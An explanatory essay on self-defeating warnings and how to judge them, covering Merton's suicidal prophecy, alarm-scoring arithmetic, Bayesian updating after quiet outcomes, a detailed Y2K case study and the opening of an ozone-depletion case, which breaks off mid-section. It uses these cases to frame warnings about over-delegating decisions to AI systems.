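# Self-defeating warnings and how to judge alerts about AI delegation

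## How a warning can prevent what it predicts

A self-defeating warning leads people to act in a way that prevents the harm it predicted, which makes the prediction look wrong afterwards. For example, a health agency might forecast thousands of deaths in an epidemic. If people stay at home in response and few die, anyone who compares the forecast with the death toll will conclude that the agency made a mistake.

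When a warning is followed by a response and then by little harm, the response may have prevented the harm, or no harm may have been coming. In the second case, the precautions wasted money, and the people who raised the alarm wrongly take credit for the lack of harm. You can't tell from the outcome alone which happened. People still argue about this in the case of Y2K, the date fault that programmers worked to fix before 1 January 2000. They will have the same argument about warnings that society is handing too many decisions to AI systems, if somebody acts on those warnings.

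### Merton's suicidal prophecy

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the pattern in 1936, in an article on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. Econlib, an online economics library, calls it a "self-defeating prediction", meaning a public prediction that proves false because it changed the course of events. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) examines the opposite case, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent, and the bank fails because depositors rush to withdraw their money.

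In a footnote to the same essay, Merton defines the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", as one that changes people's behaviour so much from what it would otherwise have been that the predicted event doesn't happen. He doesn't discuss it further in the essay. The definition is hard to apply because it requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without the prophecy, which nobody observed.

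Merton also points out that this can happen only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. A flood forecast does not lower the river, though it may lead people living nearby to leave their homes. So a warning about a natural danger can defeat itself only if people act on it, by moving away, building protection, or stopping whatever contributes to the danger.

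In Merton's bank story, the false prophet cites the collapse as proof that he was right from the beginning. When a warning defeats itself, the sceptic cites what happened as proof that the prophet was wrong. Merton invented the bank, so he can state that it was sound, but in real disputes nobody knows what would have happened without the warning.

Econlib gives the example of warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation, which it says helped spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely. These warnings were self-defeating only if famine would have come without the new methods, the methods averted it, and the warnings brought the methods about. The last condition looks the weakest, because farmers and seed companies profit from higher yields whether or not anyone fears a famine, so some of the research would probably have gone ahead anyway. If most of it would have,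 the forecasters misjudged technology and deserve no credit for the advances.

### Hazard, harm and response

A hazard is a condition that can cause damage, such as ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere or a flaw in a piece of software. Harm is the damage itself, such as skin cancers or stolen records. A real hazard can easily exist without causing harm. A software flaw may exist in millions of machines for years without any attacker using it, or a programmer may repair it the day before an attack.

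The response to a warning is what people do because of it. Steps they would have taken anyway do not count, even if those steps provided all the protection. For example, a company that had scheduled the replacement of its old computers before newspapers began warning about them was not responding to the warnings when it replaced them.

A counterfactual is what would have happened under a different response, especially no response. Nobody can observe it, so investigators estimate it, often from a comparison group of people, places or organisations that faced the same hazard but responded less, later or not at all. A common weakness of comparison groups is spillover, in which those who act also protect those who don't. For example, an unvaccinated child stays healthy partly because its classmates are vaccinated. An investigator who overlooks this will conclude from the child's good health that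 vaccination was unnecessary.

A false alarm is a warning after which no harm would have come even if no one had responded. The definition depends on what would have happened without a response, rather than on what was observed. A warning can therefore describe a hazard correctly and still be a false alarm, as when a flaw exists exactly as described but no one would have exploited it.

AI delegation occurs when people hand tasks and decisions to AI systems. For example, a hospital may let a model decide which patients a nurse sees first, or a firm may let software agents write and approve code that no engineer reads. Delegation is not inherently dangerous, but it may become a hazard if the people who remain lose the skill, time or authority to catch the system's errors.

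Much of the worry about delegation concerns structural risk, which arises from how institutions and incentives change together rather than from any single accident or misuse. Suppose one insurer automates its claims decisions and cuts its costs. Its competitors follow, and after a few years all the insurers have let go of their claims reviewers. A policyholder whose claim is wrongly refused may then find nobody left who can overturn the refusal, even though no insurer had an accident or misused its system.

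A warning about such a process may be an alert that someone issues when an indicator, such as the share of decisions that no person reviews, crosses a threshold fixed in advance. If the alert works, the response may be a new rule in one country and a few firms that quietly keep their reviewers. This response and the harm it prevents are both much harder to see than an evacuation and the harm that an evacuation prevents.

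### Two paradoxes with one name

When disaster doesn't follow preventive action, people sometimes mistakenly conclude that there was never any danger. This fallacy is called the preparedness paradox or the prevention paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) illustrates its political side with the captain of the Titanic, whom people blame for hitting the iceberg but would have given little credit for avoiding it. The post also describes a critic who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as exaggerated because the predicted disaster did not happen.

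Both names have also been used for other ideas. At a congressional hearing in 1949, General Omar Bradley used "preparedness paradox" to mean that preparing for war could bankrupt the country, but the army could not do its job without the expense. "Prevention paradox" causes more confusion, because epidemiologists had the term first and still use it for something else.

Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist in London, introduced that term in *Strategy of prevention* (1981), a paper on heart disease. He meant that a measure can do a great deal for a population but very little for each person who takes part. This happens because many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Rose liked to illustrate this with Down's syndrome and the mother's age. In the figures he used, a mother over 45 had about fifty times the risk of a mother under 30. Yet mothers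 under 30 had 51% of the affected babies and mothers of 40 and above had only 13%, because the younger group had 78% of all babies.

Later authors tend to define Rose's paradox by where the cases come from. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* does so, with the example that moderate drinkers account for more of the disease burden than heavy drinkers because there are many more of them. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, using a population sample with 29 years of follow-up. Most dementia cases arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed it. A programme that treated only the high-risk group would therefore do little to reduce the total number of cases.

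Rose's prevention paradox holds even when no one has issued a warning or made a mistake, whereas the preparedness paradox requires a warning, a response and an observer who misreads the result. In both, the people who benefit are invisible. Rose remarked that grateful patients are few in preventive medicine, where success means that something doesn't happen. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people began using "prevention paradox" to mean the observer's mistake. The term has that meaning in arguments about warnings, so Rose's own idea needs his name in front of it there.

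### How a good alarm comes to score badly

People usually evaluate alarms by their precision and hit rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by harm. The hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harms that are preceded by an alarm. Each measure has a true version, based on the harm that would occur if nobody acted, and an apparent version, based on the harm people observe after any response.

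Suppose there are 100 units, which could be patients, firms or towns, and 20 of them would suffer harm if no one acted. An alarm sounds for 24 units, including 16 of those 20. Its true precision is 16/24, or 67%, and its true hit rate is 16/20, or 80%. This is a good alarm for most purposes.

Now suppose people act on the alarm and prevent 75% of the harms among the alerted units. Of the 16 alerted units in danger, 12 escape harm and 4 do not. The 4 harms that the alarm missed still occur. The record now shows harm after 4 of 24 alarms, an apparent precision of 17%, and an alarm before 4 of 8 harms, an apparent hit rate of 50%. If people instead prevent 95% of the harms among the alerted units, an average of 0.8 remain, and the apparent precision falls to 3% and the apparent hit rate to 17%.

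| | Harms among the 24 alerted units | Harms among the other 76 | Apparent precision | Apparent hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good alarm, no response | 16 | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| Good alarm, response prevents 75% | 4 | 4 | 17% | 50% |
| Good alarm, response prevents 95% | 0.8 | 4 | 3% | 17% |
| Random alarm, no response | 4.8 | 15.2 | 20% | 24% |

The bottom row describes an alarm that picks 24 units at random and is ignored by everybody. On average it flags 4.8 of the 20 units in danger, for a precision of 20% and a hit rate of 24%. On these two measures, it scores better than the good alarm whose users responded best.

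In general, write *p* for the true precision, *r* for the true hit rate, and *e* for the share of harms among alerted units that the response prevents. Then:

apparent precision = *p*(1 − *e*)

apparent hit rate = *r*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *re*)

The second formula divides by 1 − *re* because the response also reduces the total number of harms. Without a response, a share *r* of all harms would fall on alerted units. The response prevents a fraction *e* of those, leaving 1 − *re* of the original total. As a result, the apparent hit rate stays high for longer than apparent precision as *e* rises. In the example, apparent precision drops below the random alarm's 20% once the response prevents more than 70% of harms, while the apparent hit rate stays above the random alarm's 24% until the response prevents about 92%.

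At the second figure, 92%, alerted and unalerted units suffer harm at the same rate, roughly 5%. An evaluator who has only the record, and does not know that 20 units were in danger, would find no evidence that the alarm distinguished those units from the rest. Above 92%, units with an alarm suffer less harm than units without one, so an alarm appears to indicate safety.

Rearranging the first formula gives true precision as apparent precision divided by 1 − *e*. Suppose harm follows an alarm only 3.3% of the time. If the response prevented 95% of harms, the true precision was 67%. If it prevented 90%, the true precision was 33%, and if it prevented half, 7%. If the response did nothing, the true precision was 3.3% and the alarm was nearly worthless. The author of a bad warning can therefore defend it by claiming a large *e*. True precision cannot exceed 100%, which limits the claim, but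 in this case the response could still have prevented up to 97% of harms, so the limit excludes almost no values of *e*. The value of *e* has to come from evidence outside the alarm's own record.

The formulas rely on simplifications that favour neither side in particular. They assume that the response protects only alerted units. Any spillover would also lower the harm among the other 76 and make the original 20 harder to reconstruct. The formulas also leave out any harm that the response itself does. Finally, *e* combines how many people act with how well the action works. If half the users respond to an alarm and the response prevents 90% of harms in those cases, *e* is 45%.

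Hospital prediction models can fire many times during one patient's stay. The first alert may change the treatment, which then changes the readings used for the next prediction. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) cautions against using the number of alerts in old records to estimate how many would fire in use. It concludes that precision and sensitivity, when combined across all those predictions, do not relate to any useful notion of clinical utility. It finds scores from a single fixed moment more useful, because the patient then has only two possible courses of treatment, one with the alert and one without.

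### What a quiet outcome says about the threat

A scorecard needs many units. A good many disputed warnings concern one epidemic, one date or one technology, and there the question is how far a quiet outcome should lower anyone's belief that the threat was real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once two numbers are in place. One is the belief beforehand, *b*. The other is *q*, the probability that a real threat would have stayed quiet given what people did. Assume also that harm is certain not to occur if the threat is not real. Then:

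belief after a quiet outcome = *bq* / (*bq* + 1 − *b*)

When nothing happens after a warning, that is strong evidence against the threat if people ignored it, but very weak evidence if they dealt with it competently. For example, someone might start with a 50% belief that a threat is real. If the response was good enough that a real threat would cause no harm 90% of the time, seeing no harm lowers that belief to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.50), or 47%. If nobody acted, and a real threat would cause no harm only 10% of the time, the belief falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%.

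*A strange paradox*, an April 2020 article in The Conversation, makes the same point about epidemics without the algebra. It argues that critics of a lockdown should look at how many people would have died without it, not at the actual death toll. The paradox is that the better people contain a pandemic, the less they will learn from it. The step from 50% to 47% is a numerical example of this. The article also concedes that the epidemiologists' predictions may have been wrong because of a faulty assumption or a modelling error. A mild outcome after a strong response would do little to reveal such a mistake.

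Since *q* in the formula cannot exceed 1, a quiet outcome can never raise the belief that the threat was real. At best, it leaves the belief unchanged. An official who argues that the calm proves how serious the danger was is therefore mistaken, however good the response. Small drops in belief also add up. Suppose a real threat could strike every year, and each year the response keeps it quiet with a probability of 90%. If the threat is real, ten quiet years in a row have a probability of 35%, so they lower the belief from 50% to 26%. People who have warned of the same threat through a quiet decade, with precautions in place throughout, should have become somewhat less sure of it.

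Most of the difficulty comes from *q*. Two people might both start by giving the threat a 50% chance of being real. One thinks the response was effective and puts *q* at 90%, while the other thinks it was for show and puts *q* at 10%. After the same quiet outcome, the first person's estimate is 47% and the second's is 9%. That 38-point gap comes entirely from their different beliefs about the response.

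Someone who gives each of these two views an even chance ends up with a 33% probability that the threat was real. The probability that the response was the effective kind rises from 50% to 63%, because an effective response would produce calm. This person now gives 67% to there having been no threat, 30% to a real threat and an effective response, and 3% to a real threat, a useless response and good luck. A quiet outcome can reasonably leave someone both more impressed by the precautions and more doubtful that they were needed.

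The two disputants need evidence about the response, such as a comparison group that went without it or direct measurements of whether it reduced the hazard, because studying the outcome further will not bring them closer to agreement. It also helps if the forecaster made a conditional forecast before anyone acted, giving a separate probability of harm for each possible response. Critics can then at least see what the forecaster expected the response to achieve, although only one of the responses will happen and the forecasts for the others can never be checked.

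## Y2K and the organisations that prepared little

Some governments and firms spent years repairing their computers before 1 January 2000, while others did little. Almost all of them, in both groups, got through the date without serious trouble. Critics conclude that most of the repair work was wasted. Defenders reply that the repairs also protected organisations that had not paid for them.

### The fault and the repair

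Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so that 1998 became 98. A program can reliably sort, compare and subtract such dates only if they all fall in the same century. Otherwise, a card that expires in 00 appears to have expired decades ago, and a child born in 95 appears to be 95 years old. In January 2000, the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera made the second mistake and denied some employees the state subsidy for families with children.

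In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), the software engineer Martyn Thomas describes two main ways of repairing old programs. Date expansion rewrote every year with four digits, in both the programs and all the stored data. Windowing kept the two digits and made the program work out the century, for example by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper, but it fails when dates reach the end of the window, and systems that exchange data must all use the same window.

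Engineers also worried about the chips embedded in lifts, power stations and production lines, because nobody knew how many depended on the date. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

The warnings varied widely. In 1998 footage collected by the documentary producer Retro Report, the economist Ed Yardeni puts the risk of a global recession at 40%. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that over 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address the fault, and that the worst effects might come abroad. People close to the repair often made milder forecasts. Shortly before 1 January 2000, the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which worked under United Nations auspices, expected many errors whose combined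 effect would be "moderate", according to E-Commerce Times.

John Koskinen chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort. In January 2000 he told the US Office of International Information Programs, in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that if work had stopped in early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January. Once the work was under way, he had expected no major failures. The quiet New Year is strong evidence against anyone who predicted collapse despite the repairs, but much weaker evidence against Koskinen, who predicted disaster only if the repairs stopped.

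The cost of preparing for Y2K is uncertain. The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Koskinen thought the world had spent around $200 billion, and other estimates reach $500 billion. These totals overstate what the warnings cost, because many organisations bought new systems they would have needed within two or three years anyway.

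### Quiggin's case that most of it was wasted

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, argued in the Australian press in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he concedes that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems and brought some side benefits. But he argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that the evidence for this was available by mid-1999.

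Much of Quiggin's case rests on countries and organisations that prepared little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italians repaired only critical systems. In November 1999 a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Yet Quiggin found no sign of serious computer failure in Europe when the date changed. Small businesses and schools that had not made their systems compliant reopened in January with few or no problems.

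Many small firms were unprepared by choice. Cannabis Business Times' *Small Businesses Ignoring Y2K* cites a US Small Business Administration report that 1.5 million of them planned to wait until 1 January and repair whatever broke. That was about one in fifteen of America's 23 million small businesses.

Quiggin also points out that the date change had already been partly tested. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new year months early. The research firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even if all further repair had stopped.

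That inference is sound against forecasts of hundreds of critical failures in 2000, but it cannot rule out half a dozen. If conditions in 1999 would have produced three critical failures on average, the chance of a year with none was only about 5%. The inference also assumes that the same kinds of system would fail in both years. The start of a company's financial year would not cause a chip that follows the calendar to fail, and Gartner had forecast a separate spike for embedded systems. Many organisations had also repaired at least some of their software before their 2000 financial year began.

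Quiggin also argues that any device with a chip loses the date when it loses power, for instance when someone changes its battery. A machine that stopped working whenever its date was wrong would therefore have been failing for years. He adds that computers break down all the time, and that organisations design their work to survive this.

Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure". Organisations would repair in advance the few systems that had to run without interruption, such as aircraft navigation, then monitor the rest and fix them when they broke. Evidence that a bank or an air-traffic system needed repair therefore does not contradict his proposal. The dispute is about the remaining systems, on which he thinks organisations spent most of the money.

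### What the engineers found

Engineers could measure part of the hazard directly by setting a system's clock forward and seeing what broke. In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler turned the clocks at its Sterling Heights plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same test in 1998, and its computers shut the reactor down. Thomas, who reports both cases, was defending his own trade, since he led the international Y2K work of the consultants Deloitte & Touche, but a failed clock test is good evidence whoever reports it.

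Other tests found few or no faults. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a fault. Lifts had been a standard example in the warnings, and Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. According to Koskinen, about a year of testing showed that lifts did not have a problem. For embedded chips in general, the Senate committee reports that the expected failure rate fell from 2–3% in late 1998 and early 1999 to 0.001% by the last quarter of 1999, which means the earlier forecast was at least 2,000 times too high.

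The committee still judged the effort justified, because the testimony it heard in 1998 and early 1999 had pointed to a serious threat. That testimony justifies the decision to investigate, but not the money organisations kept spending on chips after tests had found no faults. An IT worker interviewed for CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* recalled that about 70% of the concern proved unfounded, though he thought they had needed to check. He also could not remember a Y2K problem that took more than five minutes to fix, which is close to Quiggin's argument.

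Some faults survived the repairs. The most serious case Thomas describes involved PathLAN, a computer system in nine British hospitals that helped estimate the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy. From January 2000 it calculated the mothers' dates of birth wrongly, and the risk depends heavily on age. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

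PathLAN shows that fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. A wrong risk score is harder to notice than a jammed ticket machine because it looks just like a correct one, and the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone discovers the error. Quiggin's exception for critical systems covers those that must respond continuously, so it would not cover a laboratory program that runs in batches. His policy needed a second exception for systems whose errors are serious and hard to see.

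The repairs also did damage. A botched fix left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the date change. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to prevent Y2K faults produced wrong utility bills, and 20,000 customers got their bills a month late. A fair account of the repairs has to subtract this damage from their benefits.

### Under-reporting and dependence on computers

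Quiggin's comparison works only if organisations that prepared little had few failures, not just few reported ones. The President's Council argued in its final report, which Quiggin quotes, that firms rarely report a problem they fix quickly. Surveys before the rollover had found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public knew about. The Council also had no regular way of collecting reports from small businesses.

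Quiggin responds that if small firms fixed their failures so quickly that nobody else noticed, then fixing on failure worked. He seems to have the stronger argument about small firms, since the Council itself took the hidden glitches as proof that people could fix most Y2K problems without inconvenience. The 70% figure supports him less for large organisations, which often had repair teams in place when the glitches appeared. A firm without such a team might have needed much longer to fix them.

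There is independent evidence that incidents were under-reported. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's list includes malfunctions in finance, personnel and production systems at more than 15% of France's small businesses. If that figure is right, small firms had far more trouble than Quiggin allows. However, neither the committee's list nor Thomas's is reliable enough for counting failures. The committee could not verify the incidents or attribute each one to Y2K, and its list includes a half-hour power cut in Carson City with no stated cause. Thomas's list has 15 nuclear reactors shutting down in four countries, while the committee mentions only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear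 plants.

Defenders also say the countries that prepared little depended less on computers. Koskinen observed that power and telephone systems in much of the developing world ran on analogue controls, which did not use dates. Quiggin accepts that this might explain very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that a country with older machines and software should have had a worse Y2K problem if the standard account of the fault was correct.

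Italy did some Y2K work, though. Thomas quotes estimates from the Cooperation Center that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 and the United States $34 billion. The Center had no count of computers by country, so it used telephone lines as a rough substitute and got about $97 a line in Italy against $195 in the United States. Those figures cover only 1999, so they understate the gap between Italy and countries that started earlier. If the United States spent $100 billion in all, it spent about $580 a line. Even if Italy spent nothing before 1999, it spent about a sixth of that. Italy is therefore evidence about a small, late programme aimed at critical systems, which is close to what Quiggin recommended. It cannot show what would have happened to a country that made no repairs.

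### What the comparison measures

The defenders' best explanation for the late starters is spillover from other people's repairs. Software companies wrote fixes for their large customers and supplied those fixes to everybody. Multinationals repaired their foreign plants and pressed their local suppliers to do the same. Engineers who had tested lifts published the results, so other countries could leave their lifts alone.

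Repair also became cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reports that correcting one line of code was estimated to cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and that the actual cost fell to a few pennies as automated tools improved. In *Reflection on Y2K*, the American project manager D. Allen Young (2000) writes that, in his experience, the tools usually did less than advertised and created extra manual work, and testing took between half and four-fifths of the total effort. Late starters probably saved a good deal, but perhaps less than the Center claimed.

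A simple calculation shows what spillover does to the comparison. Write *h*₀ for the chance that an organisation suffers a serious failure if nobody anywhere makes repairs, *h*₁ for its chance if it does little while others make repairs, and *h*₂ for its chance if it also repairs its own systems thoroughly. Then:

benefit of all repair = *h*₀ − *h*₂ = (*h*₀ − *h*₁) + (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

Comparing Italy with Australia, or a careless firm with a careful one, measures only *h*₁ − *h*₂, the benefit of the extra work that the careful side did on its own systems. It leaves out the spillover, *h*₀ − *h*₁, which protects both sides equally.

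Suppose 20% of organisations would have had a serious failure if nobody had repaired anything. Other people's repairs cut an organisation's risk to 1%, and its own thorough repairs cut it further, to 0.5%. An investigator who compares careful organisations with careless ones will find a benefit of half a percentage point, but the true benefit of all the repairs is 19.5 points. If the investigator uses this comparison to test whether Y2K was dangerous, the spillover from other people's repairs biases the answer towards "no danger".

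Many Y2K warnings implied that each organisation was in serious danger unless it checked its own systems device by device. If that had been true, the organisations that skipped the checks would have suffered, and there were too many of them for under-reporting to hide widespread disaster. The warnings were wrong on this point, and much of the device-by-device checking probably prevented very little.

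Quiggin objects that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia should have done the same. This is a strong argument for Australia alone, but it fails as advice to everybody, because somebody has to write the corrections and test the lifts first. Koskinen said that the big banks could never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999. Quiggin could answer that the banks' main systems were among the critical systems he would have repaired anyway, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests.

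Spillover can also be used to excuse a useless precaution, since anyone can say that the precaution protected the people who ignored it. That claim needs its own evidence, and for Y2K there is some. Shared corrections should have protected the organisations that installed them and left the others exposed. The Senate committee lists merchants who charged customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade from the payment company CyberCash, and a small trucking firm in Portland that lost access to its accounts after skipping an upgrade to its business software. These cases suggest that the corrections mattered, but also that failing to install one was often a nuisance rather than a disaster, and that the firm could install it afterwards.

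### The records that would have settled it

A better comparison would have used organisations that did the same job with similar equipment, such as American emergency call centres. Nextgov's *Half of nation's 911 centers are Y2K-ready* (1999) reports a survey of more than 2,700 centres, of which only 50% were ready on 1 October 1999. Someone could have recorded which centres were still unready on 31 December, what software each ran, and what went wrong in January. The lists of failures mention trouble in a few localities but not whether those centres had been ready. The 911 system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down on 29 December during Y2K testing.

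The most useful record would have cost little to make. Before installing a repair, an organisation could have run a copy of the old program on a separate machine with the clock set to January 2000, and written down what failed, how soon anyone would have noticed, and how long a fix took. A few hundred such trials, on randomly chosen systems, would have let investigators estimate what the repairs prevented and compare that with the cost. They would also have needed to know which systems relied on a supplier's correction, since a firm that waits for a system to fail before fixing it depends on somebody having written the fix.

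Chrysler and the Swedish utility ran something like the first half of this trial, but people remember such tests for their dramatic results, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them. Kraft's figures are more informative because they include the controllers that worked.

Quiggin found no serious evaluation after the event. Officials estimated that Australia's programme had cost A$12 billion across the economy, but the 17-page report on it did not attempt to weigh costs against benefits. The American Council's final report was about 30 pages long and mostly summarised the Council's own activities. Governments closed their Y2K offices within months and so lost the chance to collect good records.

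Without those records, people have relied on opinion. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM that defends ordinary programmers, argues that organisations probably spent 99% of the repair money well, because money spent on correcting a fault cannot be wasted. But an organisation wastes money if it spends a million dollars to fix a fault that would only have printed the wrong year on an invoice. Quiggin's "most" is also a judgement rather than a measurement, though he has more evidence for it.

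### Incentives to over-warn and to under-prepare

Quiggin explains the overspending mainly by who would have taken the blame. A manager who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little thanks for the money saved, and if a system broke down, he could expect blame and perhaps a lawsuit. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk for a manager, because he could credit the programme if nothing went wrong. Quiggin thinks the threat of litigation helps to explain why English-speaking countries, where such lawsuits are common, put in so much more effort than others.

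People on the other side describe the same incentives. Koskinen remarked that after a major failure, no company head could have defended himself by pointing to the money he had saved. Young described Y2K work as "all guts, no glory if we succeeded, and all blame had we failed". On 2 January 2000, before most businesses had reopened, American officials were already calling the quiet weekend a major managerial accomplishment and well worth the billions spent, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000) reports.

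The same pressures distorted what experts told their superiors. Stuart Umpleby, a management scholar at George Washington University, describes a British project manager who privately expected small effects but did not tell his top managers, because he needed their commitment to get the changes made. Thomas also accepts that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and services and partly to get anyone to act. The exaggeration may have helped get systems repaired, but it left people somewhat less likely to trust the next warning.

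Elected politicians often have the opposite incentive. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared records of natural disasters, government spending and votes in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster. Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. Voters did not reward spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 in future damage. They conclude that governments spend too little on preparedness because voters give them no reason to spend more.

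We cannot tell from votes why people failed to reward preparation. They may have cared about it but not known that it happened, since a relief cheque is much easier to notice than a reinforced riverbank. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises 2022 work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think. Both findings could be true, because a voter may support preparedness when asked about it and still forget it on election day.

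Y2K escaped the usual neglect for reasons few other threats share. The deadline was fixed and close, so the people who paid for the repair would still be in their jobs when it arrived. By 1997 most audit firms had also told their clients to get critical systems certified or risk trouble over their accounts. A flood, by contrast, may not come for forty years, and no auditor refuses to sign the accounts in the meantime because the defences are inadequate. Fear of blame therefore encourages too much preparation when people can trace a failure to a named manager on a known date, and too little when the harm is distant and nobody in particular will answer for it.

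### Y2K in the argument about AI

People on both sides of the 2026 dispute over AI warnings cite Y2K. Those who call the warnings hype recall that experts predicted catastrophe, consultants made money, and little happened. Those who take the warnings seriously reply that little happened because engineers fixed the problem, and that AI needs a similar effort. In 2017 Thomas was already complaining that people cited Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change.

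The sceptics are right that the chip forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands and that the small firms that waited came to little harm. Their opponents are right that real systems would have stopped, as the clock tests showed. Italy's experience does not show that the hazard was imaginary, nor does the quiet New Year show that the whole effort was necessary.

Even a final verdict on Y2K would be of little help in judging warnings that people are handing too many decisions to AI systems. Y2K had a known cause, an exact date and a complete, if expensive, repair, and engineers could test for it by changing a clock. Excessive delegation to AI has none of these features. The 2026 warnings about software flaws are a closer match to Y2K, since unpatched systems can serve as a comparison group. For AI delegation, somebody would first have to find an equivalent of the clock test, perhaps switching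 an AI system off for a day to see whether the staff can still do the work.

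## Ozone and the measurement of hazard apart from harm

The ozone warnings of the 1970s also led to a costly response, and most people noticed no disaster afterwards. They are easier to judge than the Y2K warnings because scientists kept measuring the hazard while governments dealt with it. Researchers have decades of readings of ozone and the chemicals that destroy it, so they can see what the response changed without first agreeing on how many people would have become ill.

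Ozone is a molecule made of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 km above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after they escape. The gases hardly react with anything and do not dissolve in rain, which made them safe to use in a kitchen but also meant that nothing near the ground removed them. Over years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart. This frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

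Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which forms more ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride.

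Ozone destruction is much faster over Antarctica in spring. According to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, a ring of winds called the polar vortex holds in air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. The stable chlorine compounds react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which begin to destroy the ozone. Molina and Rowland did not know about these cloud reactions in 1974.

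### From the warning to the treaty

Early forecasts of the damage varied widely. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued CFC use would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone. It raised the figure to about 16% in 1979 and cut it to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists corrected their estimates of reaction speeds. Anyone who read only the 1984 report could reasonably have thought the danger was fading. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before the estimate fell.

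Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey then reported a loss that no forecast had included, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica* (1985). Their October readings from Halley Bay, a station on the Antarctic coast, went back to 1957. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer 1 mm thick at ground-level pressure. The October average at Halley Bay fell from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984. The "hole" is the area with fewer than 220 units (Kovac, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, 2026).

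Chlorine was one of several possible causes. Some scientists thought that an active sun had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Others thought that ozone-poor air was rising from below. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 took measurements that could distinguish between these explanations. Nitrogen oxides were scarce inside the vortex, which was evidence against the solar explanation. Nitrous oxide, a gas that comes from the ground, was also scarce, so the air was sinking, not rising. Instruments on a converted spy plane showed that chlorine monoxide rose steeply inside the vortex and that ozone fell in the same places.

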